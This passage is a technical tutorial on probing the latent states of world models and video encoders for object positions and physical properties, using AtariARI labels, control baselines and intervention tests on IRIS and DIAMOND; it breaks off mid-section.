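# Probing world models and video encoders for objects and physical properties

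## What a latent state is and how a probe reads it

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts how an environment changes over time, usually in response to an agent's actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) traces the idea to model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a task by trial and error and uses a learned model of its surroundings to try out actions before taking them. Self-supervised video models are closely related and learn from unlabelled video, often by predicting the hidden part of a clip from the visible part.

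Models of both kinds compress their input. One frame of an Atari game has 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or about 100,000 numbers, and a world model may encode the same frame in a few hundred or a few thousand. This shorter description, a vector or a set of vectors, is called the latent state. Its entries are learned in training and no programmer assigns them meanings, so nobody can look up the entry for a ball's height as they could in the memory of a physics simulator.

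A probe is a small model trained to predict a known fact, such as the ball's height, from the latent states of a larger model whose weights stay fixed. If the predictions stay accurate on new episodes, the latent states contain information about the height. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites an early example from 2017, in which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear classifiers, which they called probes, to study the inner layers of neural networks. Much of the later work on the method's pitfalls concerns language models, but the pitfalls also apply to games and video.

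### The recurrent state-space model

A world model has two jobs: to encode the current observation into a latent state, and to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, combined the two in the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, which they built for an agent called PlaNet. Its successors, the Dreamer agents, kept the design. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, write the core of the DreamerV3 version as follows, where x is an observation, a an action, t the time step, and "~" means "drawn at random from":

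- deterministic state: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- posterior, or encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- prior, or dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- decoder: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The latent state is h and z joined together. At each step, the recurrent network f updates h from the previous latent state and the last action, and the prior then predicts z from h alone. If a ball drops onto a peg and may bounce left or right, a good prior spreads its probability over both directions. When the image arrives, the posterior uses it to concentrate the probability on one direction.

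The 2018 paper explains why the latent state has two parts. A purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its errors. A purely random model has trouble carrying information across many time steps. In the experiments, planning worked well only with both parts. The current image enters the latent state only through z, so a probe on hₜ alone can read information from earlier observations and actions but nothing from the frame at time t.

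Training compares the model with recorded experience. A prediction loss penalises errors in the reconstructed image, the reward and a flag for whether the episode continues. Two further losses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

- dynamics loss: max(1, KL[sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])
- representation loss: max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ))])

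The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds its argument constant, so the dynamics loss moves only the prior towards the posterior and the representation loss moves only the posterior towards the prior. The representation loss, which has a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight, makes latent states easier to predict but may cause them to lose detail. Both losses are constant when the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), because a model could otherwise make prediction trivial by leaving the image out of z.

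Planning uses only the prior to predict future states, because the posterior needs the image xₜ and the agent has no images of the future. PlaNet starts from the encoded current state, samples many candidate action sequences, runs each one forward through f and the prior, and adds up the predicted rewards without generating images. It then samples again around the best sequences, takes one action, and replans when the next image arrives. DreamerV3 trains its decision-making networks on sequences predicted with f and the prior, starting from encoded states of stored experience.

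An encoded state is a pair (h, z) in which z comes from the posterior, which uses the real observation. In an imagined state, z comes from the prior, and from the second step of a rollout onwards h also depends on earlier imagined values. Both have the same shape, so a probe can run on either, but one fitted on encoded states can lose accuracy on imagined ones. Training gives some reason to expect this, because the two KL losses compare the prior and posterior one step ahead. Hafner and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that the best one-step predictor is generally not the best predictor over many steps when the model has limited capacity.

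What a probe can find also depends on what the larger model learned to predict. Dreamer learns to reconstruct pixels, which favors keeping anything visible, roughly in proportion to the number of pixels involved. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that a model of limited capacity may use it to represent a predictable background and neglect a small moving object on which the task depends. Decoder-free models, such as the video encoder V-JEPA, instead predict latent features. Such a model could score perfectly by mapping every input to the same constant vector, a failure known as collapse. One common remedy is to take the prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Other models learn from reward and value, where value is the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards. MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, learns to predict both, along with its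 own policy. This training does not directly favor keeping an object that never affects the score, and it provides little to learn from where rewards are rare. Many systems combine these signals. Dreamer predicts reward as well as pixels, and TD-MPC, a planner for control tasks, predicts latent features, reward and value.

### Fitting a probe

The researcher freezes the large model, runs it over recorded episodes and stores the latent state for every frame. Each latent state then gets a label from the ground-truth state, which comes from a simulator or a game's memory. The researcher trains the probe on some of the episodes, chooses its settings using a second set, and reports only its score on a third.

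The data has to be split by episode. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split by frame would put near-copies of the training data in the test set. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 253 scenes, each with two physically possible and two impossible clips. They took this precaution by keeping the four clips of each scene together when they divided the scenes into 151 for training, 51 for validation and 51 for testing.

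Write s for a latent state, y for the true value and ŷ for the probe's prediction. A linear probe takes a weighted sum:

ŷ = wᵀs + b

Ridge regression, the usual way to fit it to a continuous quantity, picks the w and b that minimise Σ(yᵢ − wᵀsᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖². The penalty λ keeps the weights small, which helps when the latent state has many entries and the episodes are few. There is an exact solution. If S is the matrix with one training state per row, and both S and y have had their means subtracted, then

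w = (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹Sᵀy and b = ȳ − wᵀs̄,

where I is the identity matrix and the bars mark training means. For categories, such as which room an agent is in, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and a softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

An MLP probe (for "multilayer perceptron") puts at least one hidden layer between input and output:

ŷ = W₂σ(W₁s + b₁) + b₂

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

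Video encoders produce one vector, or token, for each patch of each short stretch of frames, often thousands per clip. A linear or MLP probe usually takes the average of them. An attentive probe learns which tokens should count. With tokens s₁ to s_N, a learned query vector u and learned matrices K and V,

αᵢ = exp(uᵀKsᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(uᵀKsⱼ/√d) and ŷ = wᵀ(Σᵢ αᵢVsᵢ) + b,

where d is the length of u. If every αᵢ equals 1/N, this reduces to a linear probe on the average. Punzo and colleagues used a stronger version, with a layer that lets the tokens exchange information before the final pooling.

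Four metrics recur in probing studies. In the table, TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives.

| Metric | Suited to | Definition | Uninformed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | yes/no facts and categories | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 for always "no"; 2p/(1 + p) for always "yes", if a share p of cases is positive |
| R² | continuous quantities | 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² | 0 for always predicting the mean |
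| Pearson r | continuous quantities | covariance of y and ŷ, divided by the product of their standard deviations | about 0 |
| AUC | yes/no facts with a graded score | chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one | 0.5 |

F1 is more useful than accuracy for rare events. If a key is on screen in 5 frames out of 100, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time but has an F1 of zero. F1 can also mislead, because always answering "yes" on evenly balanced labels gives 0.67. For a property with many categories, researchers compute F1 for each category and average the results. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a cut-off between "yes" and "no". R² drops when predictions have the wrong scale or offset, while Pearson r is unaffected by either.

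### A worked example

Suppose a latent state has only two entries and a ball's height runs from 0 to 10. The probe trains on four frames:

| Training state (s₁, s₂) | True height | Shuffled height |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 9 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | 7 | 9 |
| (−1, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 7 |

With λ = 0 and the true heights, the formula gives ŷ = 5 + 3s₁ + 1.5s₂. Four frames from another episode provide the test:

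| Test state | True height | Prediction | Prediction after shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 | 8 | 6.5 |
| (0, 1) | 6 | 6.5 | 2 |
| (0, −1) | 4 | 3.5 | 8 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |

The squared errors of the first probe add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5. The true heights have a mean of 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 16 + 1 + 1 + 16 = 34. So R² = 1 − 2.5/34 = 0.93, and Pearson r is 0.98. Setting λ to 1 shrinks the weights to 2.4 and 1.2. R² falls to 0.85 but r stays at 0.98, because the predictions keep their pattern but are less spread out.

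*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of language models, defines the control as permuting the training labels while leaving the model's states and the test labels unchanged. Training the probe on the shuffled label column gives ŷ = 5 + 1.5s₁ − 3s₂. The squared errors on the test frames sum to 44.5, so R² is 1 − 44.5/34 = −0.31, which is worse than guessing the mean every time. With so few frames, a single shuffle is weak evidence, because one of the 24 possible orderings is the correct one. The average R² over all 24 orderings is −0.45.

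### Control baselines

Shuffling the labels shows how high a probe can score when states and labels are unrelated. Punzo and colleagues applied this control to their attentive probe, which has enough capacity that it might simply be memorising. On pairs of similar videos, one physically plausible and one not, the probe on V-JEPA classified 97.3% of videos correctly. When retrained on labels shuffled within each pair, it scored 50.6%, about chance.

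A random-network baseline compares a probe's score on the trained model with its score on an untrained copy. An untrained network with random weights still turns different images into different vectors, and a convolutional one roughly preserves where things are on the screen, so a probe may well be able to read a ball's position from it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from an encoding that loses no information. The gap between the two scores is therefore what training contributed, and an R² of 0.9 means little if the untrained copy reaches 0.88.

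Hewitt and Liang tested the probe itself, using a language model called ELMo. They gave each word a random but fixed label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the random labels, while an MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The MLP probe's high tagging score is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced its random-label score to 80.6% and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points. The control does not completely isolate the probe, because random-label accuracy also depends on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially when a randomly initialised network replaced the trained one, which is a good reason to run both the random-label and random-network baselines.

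A state can contain a property that a nonlinear probe recovers and a linear probe misses, because a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the state's entries plus a constant. Take the four training states above and suppose the heights were 8, 2, 2 and 8, so that the ball is high when the two entries have the same sign and low when they differ. The best linear probe has weights of zero and predicts 5 every time. An MLP probe with two hidden units can get every frame right by computing 2 + 3|s₁ + s₂|. In the video-pair test, where a pair counts as correct only if the probe classifies both videos correctly, linear probes on V-JEPA scored 47.5%, probes with hidden layers scored 87.7% and probes with attention scored 95.0%.

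If a linear probe succeeds, the latent state holds the quantity in a form that a single later layer could read directly. If the probe fails, the quantity may still be present, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* stresses. If a nonlinear probe then succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because the probe may be computing the quantity itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining neural networks internally, distinguishes what a representation encodes from what can merely be computed from it, and advises researchers to prefer simple probes. Even a clear linear success does not show whether the model uses the quantity, so researchers working on the Atari world models IRIS and DIAMOND also altered the latent states and checked what changed.

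## Atari encoders read against the game's memory

An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of working memory (RAM), where a game stores what changes during play, such as the positions of its characters, the clock and the room the player is in. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for running these games in research, provides these bytes at every time step but does not label them. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) worked out what the important bytes mean in 22 games and released the result as the Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI). They used linear probes to compare several ways of training an image encoder without rewards or labels.

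### Labels from 128 bytes

Atari enthusiasts had published source code and commented disassemblies (machine code translated into readable instructions, with notes) for many games. Anand and colleagues used these to find which byte of memory held each variable, and wrote a wrapper around the emulator that returns the variables' values as labels with every frame. They sorted a little over 300 variables into five categories.

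| Category | Labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agent position | 39 | coordinates of any character the player controls |
| Small-object position | 27 | the ball in Breakout and Pong, the torpedo in Seaquest |
| Other positions | 124 | the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, the ice floes in Frostbite |
| Score, clock, lives, display | 49 | the oxygen meter in Seaquest |
| Miscellaneous | 70 | whether each Breakout block remains, the room number in Montezuma's Revenge |

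Some games have many more labels than others. Asteroids has 30 under "other positions" alone, while Boxing has seven altogether. Each game's score is an average over categories, so the single paddle coordinate in Breakout counts as much as the game's 31 miscellaneous labels combined.

The labels do not exactly describe the screen. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, built a related tool that lists the objects in each frame. They tracked objects by colour, correlated the objects' positions with each of the 128 bytes, and altered single bytes to see what changed in the picture. Many games add an offset to a stored position before drawing the object, and some bytes mix several quantities. Kangaroo, for example, stores the player's height as a category. By their count, AtariARI provides all the information needed to play 16 of its 22 games.

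A constant offset doesn't harm a probe that treats each byte value as a separate category. Missing presence flags are more serious. If a byte still holds a position after the object has disappeared, the probe has to predict a position that no encoder can get from the image.

### The probes

Every method in the 2019 comparison used the same convolutional network, which turns one greyscale frame of 210 by 160 pixels into a latent state of 256 numbers. A single frame shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving. Single-frame input still suits the labels, which are mostly positions, counts and flags.

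A byte can take 256 values, so each variable got a linear classifier with one output per value. Each classifier has 256 × 256 weights and 256 constants, or 65,792 parameters. It treats the values as unrelated categories, so placing the ball one step from its true position counts as the same error as placing it on the other side of the screen. Many of the errors behind an F1 of 0.5 on a coordinate may therefore be near misses.

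Anand and colleagues trained each probe on 35,000 frames, with 5,000 more for validation and 10,000 for testing. They dropped any variable whose entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ over the values it takes in the data, fell below 0.6. A byte that has one value in 90% of frames and another in the rest has an entropy of 0.33 (with natural logarithms) and is left out, because a probe could score well on it by nearly always giving the same answer. They also removed duplicates between the training and test sets, since Atari games repeat their opening screens.

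The frames came from an agent that pressed buttons at random. In a second set of experiments, they came from an agent trained for 50 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. The trained agent still took a random action 20% of the time.

### The ST-DIM objective

The paper's own training method, Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax (ST-DIM), is contrastive, meaning the encoder learns by telling a true match from false ones. The encoder is φ, and φ(x) is its 256-number output for frame x. The vector φₘ,ₙ(x) comes from one of its middle layers and describes the patch at row m and column n, which covers about a sixteenth of the frame. One training step works as follows.

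1. Draw a batch of 64 pairs of consecutive frames, (xₜ, xₜ₊₁), from the recorded play.
2. For each location (m, n), compare the whole current frame with the same patch in every "next" frame of the batch. The score for a candidate frame x* is g = φ(xₜ)ᵀ W φₘ,ₙ(x*), where W is a learned matrix. One candidate is the true next frame and the other 63 come from elsewhere in the recordings.
3. Compute the loss −log[exp(g for the true frame) / Σ exp(g for each of the 64 candidates)] and add it up over all locations.
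4. Do the same with the patch vector φₘ,ₙ(xₜ) in place of φ(xₜ), using a second learned matrix, and add the two losses.
5. Adjust the encoder and both matrices to reduce the total.

If all 64 scores are equal, each term is log 64, or 4.16. If the true frame scores 6 and the others 0, the term drops to 0.15. Minimising the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two frames, which measures how much one frame reveals about the other.

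Suppose one patch contains the ball. The 64 candidates for that patch mostly share the same background, so encoding the wall behind the ball doesn't lower the loss. The encoder can pick the right candidate only by recording where the ball is.

For a fixed candidate, the score is also a weighted sum of the entries of φ(xₜ), which pushes the encoder to represent information in a form that a linear model can read. This is by design, but it means that ST-DIM trains for something close to what the benchmark measures.

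### Scores by method and category

Six other entries in the table need a word. The majority guess always gives the commonest value in the training data. The random network is the same encoder with its initial weights. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses a frame and reconstructs it, while the pixel-prediction model generates the next frame. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) matches a summary of past frames to later latent states. The supervised network learns encoder and probe together from the labels. These are mean F1 scores on data from the random agent:

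| Category | Majority | Random network | VAE | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Agent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other positions | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives, display | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
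| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Mean over the 22 games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The VAE recovers balls and missiles no better than an untrained network, probably because its pixel loss favours large shapes. Leaving out a ball that covers 8 of the frame's 33,600 pixels affects 0.02% of the loss terms, while slightly blurring a 600-pixel character affects many more. ST-DIM gives each patch its own matching task, so the patch with the ball counts as much as any other. When Anand and colleagues compared whole frames instead of patches, the small-object score fell from 0.51 to 0.37.

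Even the supervised network scored only 0.66 on small objects. Near misses and labels for objects that have vanished may both lower the score. Skilled play also made the task harder. On frames from the PPO agent, ST-DIM's small-object score fell to 0.41 and its overall mean to 0.62.

Encoders trained with a pixel loss sometimes do better in this comparison. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) reports a test on a simulated body whose physical state has 24 dimensions, including orientations, velocities and height. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.78 on an encoder trained to reconstruct the image, against 0.47 on a decoder-free encoder trained to predict latent features. The moving body probably fills enough of the image for a pixel loss to preserve it. However, a model trained to predict the encoder's future states accumulated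 less error over 47 steps with the decoder-free encoder.

### Boxing: the clock and the boxers

In Boxing, two boxers seen from above move around a ring while a clock at the edge of the screen counts down. The F1 scores for all seven labels are below. "Whole-frame" is the version of ST-DIM without patches.

| Variable | VAE | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM | Whole-frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
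| Clock | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Player's score | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Opponent's score | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Player, x | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Opponent, x | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Player, y | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Opponent, y | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

CPC's encoder captures the clock well but retains little about the boxers. Its contrastive loss trains it only to pick the next frame from a set of candidates, and few frames in a batch show the same time. An encoder that records the clock can therefore pick correctly almost every time. The loss is then close to its minimum, so training does little to make the encoder record anything else. ST-DIM largely avoids this problem because most patches don't contain the clock, and in those patches the candidates differ only in the boxers.

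The pixel-prediction model has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The clock's few digits barely affect its loss, but its scores on the boxers' positions are about as good as ST-DIM's. Anand and colleagues therefore suggested combining the two approaches.

CPC's overall score of 0.29 for Boxing doesn't reflect any of the three results it averages, which are 0.65 for the clock and scores, 0.12 for the player's position and 0.10 for the opponent's.

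*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a decoder-free world model. The scene had two balls, one that moved by itself and one that the agent controlled. Distances between latent states correlated with the position of the self-moving ball (0.40) but not with that of the controlled ball (−0.0008), although the task was to steer the controlled ball to a target. The model's safeguard against collapse kept the latent states varied but did not determine which objects they described.

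### What the random network's 0.44 means

An untrained convolutional network keeps enough of the screen's layout for linear probes to reach a mean F1 of 0.44, three times the majority guess, but its score varies widely between games. It scores 0.75 on Hero and 0.17 on Pong. ST-DIM scores 0.93 on Hero and 0.81 on Pong, so training adds 0.18 on Hero and 0.64 on Pong. ST-DIM closes 79% of the gap between the majority guess and the supervised score, but 63% of the gap between the random network and the supervised score. Pixel prediction closes 37% of that second gap, and the VAE scores below the random network.

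Training can also make an encoder worse. One variant of ST-DIM took its false candidates from a different game, so the encoder could succeed just by recognising the game. This variant's mean F1 was 0.26.

Training on reward can have the same effect. In a preliminary test, Anand and colleagues probed the features of the trained PPO agents and got a mean score of 0.27, against 0.38 for the random network on the same frames. The Pong agent had a mean reward of 21, the highest possible, but its features scored 0.09. It must have been using something on the screen to win every point, but the linear probes could not recover the labelled variables from its features.

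In *Reasoning-Modulated Representations*, Veličković, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern with Agent57, a much stronger game-playing agent. They collected frames from its 32 policies, because a random player may never reach much of a game, and trained probes to predict individual bits of RAM in 24 games. On Pong, Agent57's features scored 0.39 and those of C-SWM, a contrastive world model, scored 0.75. On Freeway the scores were 0.42 and 0.91. The paper's explanation is that training on reward favours what the agent can control and filters out the rest of the scene.

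*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) has since used untrained encoders in agents for Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. The convolutional layers keep their random starting weights, and only the later layers learn to play.

Newer probing studies also use a probe on the raw observation as a control, which AtariARI's comparison lacked. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used one to check whether an agent for a box-pushing puzzle represented its future moves or the probe was computing them itself. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND using the AtariARI labels for Breakout and Pong, with raw pixels, a random model and shuffled labels as controls.

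### Frames with missing pixels

The original benchmark gives the encoder the full screen. Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, hid part of it behind random noise. Their method, MST-DIM, keeps the ST-DIM objective but trains the encoder to match a masked current frame to an unmasked next frame. They used the same probes and settings as the 2019 paper and tested on 20 games, after dropping three and adding one.

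| Condition | Mean F1 | Small objects |
|---|---|---|
| ST-DIM, full frames throughout | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| ST-DIM trained on full frames, probed with 40% masked | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Supervised, 40% masked | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| MST-DIM, 40% masked in training and probing | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Masking most obviously affects small objects, since noise can cover a ball entirely. The training mask didn't have to match the probing mask. The mean was 0.61 with 60% masked in training and 0.50 with 80%. In Boxing, ST-DIM fell from 0.59 to 0.11 on masked frames, and MST-DIM brought the score back to 0.53. Freeway was the main exception, at 0.81 on full frames and 0.27 with MST-DIM.

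The supervised network did surprisingly poorly. It has the same architecture and sees the labels, so in principle it could learn whatever MST-DIM learned. The masked frames evidently still contained the information, and the 0.33 reflects how the network trained. A supervised score is therefore not a true ceiling. Meng and colleagues give no score for a random network on masked frames, so it is unclear how much of the 0.64 an untrained encoder would have reached.

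### Later uses of the labels

*State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (Meng, Goodwin and colleagues, 2023) extended ST-DIM with several output heads, each meant to cover a different region of the data, and reported a mean F1 of 0.75 on 19 games, compared with 0.72 for ST-DIM. The original 2019 paper reported 0.68 for ST-DIM, but that mean included three more games (Berzerk, River Raid and Yars' Revenge), which were among its weakest. Without them, the 2019 mean is also 0.72. Widening plain ST-DIM from 256 outputs to 16,384 lowered the mean to 0.70. On Freeway the wide version averaged 0.30 over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.36, so some runs failed almost completely. The comparison does not include a random network with the wider output, which matters because a wider output gives the probe more features to use.

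Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, objected to probing for RAM variables because the labels must be handcrafted for each environment and nobody had shown that the scores predict how well an agent will play. They proposed probing instead for whether a reward occurs in a given state and which action an expert would take. Across nine Atari games, the reward probe's ranking of encoders correlated strongly with the performance of agents built on them (p < 0.001). The reward probe needs no handcrafted labels, which AtariARI lacks for five of the nine games. *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023) used both probes on its own Atari encoders.

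A reward probe indicates whether an encoder will be useful for playing, but it cannot show that the encoder has failed to encode a boxer. RAM labels can, and researchers still use them. *APF+* (2025) used them in training an agent, with the ball's two coordinates and the paddle's position as the variables for Breakout. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) rebuilds the console as a differentiable program, so that in principle a researcher can trace how a change in one byte affects the picture. In a comparison of only 30 frames for memory and 60 for pixels, it matched an existing emulator on every frame.

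The labeled variables are also correlated, as in any data recorded from play. In Pong the computer's paddle follows the ball, so a probe can estimate the paddle's position from the ball's and appear to show that the encoder has recorded both. *MotionJEPA* (2026) raises this problem and avoids it with a synthetic Pong in which the starting positions and actions are random and the agent moves both paddles. In the original games a researcher would have to break the correlation by hand, for instance by using OCAtari's function for writing to RAM to put the ball and the paddle in unrelated places before reading the probe.

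## IRIS and DIAMOND: reading Atari world models and testing the reading by intervention

The encoders in the AtariARI comparison only turn a frame into a latent state, but a world model also predicts the next frame. A researcher who has found the ball in a world model's latent state can therefore change the ball's position there and see whether the prediction changes too. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Xinyu Zhang tried this with IRIS and also probed DIAMOND, a very different model.

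### How the two models predict a frame

IRIS predicts Atari play much as a language model predicts text. An autoencoder compresses each 64-by-64 frame into a four-by-four grid of vectors and replaces each vector with one of 512 learned codes, so a frame becomes a sequence of 16 tokens. A ten-layer transformer then takes the tokens of past frames and the player's actions and gives each of the 512 codes a probability of being the next token. Each layer outputs a vector of 256 numbers per token, and these vectors are the latent states that Zhang probed.

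DIAMOND works directly on images. It generates the next frame by starting from random noise and removing the noise in a few steps, guided by recent frames and actions. The denoising network is a U-Net, with four encoder stages that shrink the image, a bottleneck that holds the most compressed version, and four decoder stages that enlarge it again. Skip connections copy each encoder stage's output to a decoder stage, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. DIAMOND has no separate memory, so only the generated frames carry information forward.

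### What the probes recovered

Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game and took the labels from the console's RAM. For Breakout they were the ball's two coordinates, the paddle's horizontal position and the score. For Pong they were the ball's coordinates and the heights of both paddles. A ridge regression and an MLP probe read each label from each layer, with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The best-layer R² values for Breakout were:

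| Probe input | Ball, x | Ball, y | Paddle, x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, MLP | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

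The paddle and score results can't show what the models learned, because a linear probe on raw pixels does just as well, but the ball results are informative. Both models scored much higher on the ball in Pong than in Breakout, and in Pong IRIS reached 0.97 with a linear probe and DIAMOND 0.98. Zhang attributes the difference to Pong's simpler picture. The Breakout scores may also be lower because some RAM bytes hold a position even when no ball is in play.

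The controls are hard to interpret. A well-regularised probe on shuffled labels should score about 0, so a score of −0.5 suggests that the probe had enough inputs to fit noise in the training frames. The untrained model scored −1.14 on the paddle, even though the paddle is visible in the image. Untrained encoders in the AtariARI comparison did far better than a majority guess. Overfitting probably explains the negative scores, and a stronger penalty might have raised the untrained model's score on the ball as well. The ball is readable from both trained models, but the table doesn't show how much of that is due to training.

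Probing deeper layers of IRIS improved scores only slightly. The autoencoder's output scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the best transformer layer, the fifth, scored 0.85. Zhang suggests that the autoencoder handles spatial layout and the transformer handles change over time, which probes for single-frame labels cannot test. In DIAMOND, the early encoder stages scored as low as −1.45 and the bottleneck reached 0.81. One decoder stage scored −0.27 with a linear probe and 0.91 with an MLP probe, so it encoded the ball's position nonlinearly. In Pong, the same stage scored 0.95 with a linear probe.

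### Shifting the hidden state

A probe can read the ball from values that the rest of the network ignores. To test for this, Zhang took the weight vector of the linear probe at layer 5 of IRIS, scaled it to length 1, and added a multiple of it to the layer's hidden state h:

h′ = h + αŵ

This changes the probe's output by α times the length of the original weight vector. Zhang ran the remaining layers on h′ and measured the KL divergence between the altered and unaltered next-token predictions. In Breakout, the divergence rose with the size of α, with a correlation of 0.97 for each ball coordinate and for the paddle. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these directions and relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's.

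The correlation is weak evidence for this. KL divergence is 0 when nothing changes and is never negative, so for modest shifts it grows roughly as α². A perfect parabola sampled evenly from zero upwards has a correlation of √(15/16), or 0.97, with α, whatever its scale. A random direction would give about the same correlation as long as it affected the output. Zhang reports no shifts along random directions, so there is no baseline to compare the 0.97 with.

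The size of the effect is more informative. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.002 nats means that at most about 3% of the probability moved between tokens, and a divergence of 0.033 nats means at most about 13% did. When Zhang instead replaced the token covering the score and part of the bricks, the divergence exceeded 1 nat and about half of the predicted tokens changed.

These measurements also don't show whether the ball moved to the right place in the predicted frame. The layers after the fifth respond somewhat to the probe's direction, but they may not use it as the ball's position. Zhang reports no such intervention on DIAMOND.

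### Comparing an edit with the true outcome

A stricter test compares the edited prediction with the frame the game would have produced if the ball had been elsewhere. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) ran this test in two environments whose simulators they could edit directly. They trained transformers of the same size, about 25 million parameters, on 18 million sequences from each version of each environment.

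In the board game Othello, the model predicts the next move from a list of earlier moves, without the board as input. The ground-truth state labels each of the 64 cells as empty, mine or theirs. An edit flips the colour of one piece after 20 moves, and the model should then predict the legal moves on the altered board.

Rayworld is a flat area that an observer sees through a fan of 128 rays. Two discs cross it in straight lines at constant speed. Each ray returns the brightness of the nearest disc it hits, or 0 if it hits nothing, so a frame is a row of 128 numbers. The ground-truth state consists of eight numbers, the position and velocity of each disc. An edit moves one disc to a random position without changing its velocity.

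The main score, the Edit Index, covers only the rays or cells that the edit should change. If d_new is the prediction's error against the edited world and d_old its error against the unedited one, the index is (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new). It runs from −1, when the prediction matches the unedited world exactly, to +1, when it matches the edited world exactly. A second score, Edit Fidelity, measures how much the edit reduces the error over the whole output, so damage elsewhere lowers it. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit method as successful if its index is at least 0.4 and its fidelity at least 0.25. Researchers who steered motion direction in the video encoder V-JEPA 2 checked their edits with a second probe, which is a less direct test than comparing predictions with the edited world.

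They compared three ways of editing a latent state z towards a target state s*:

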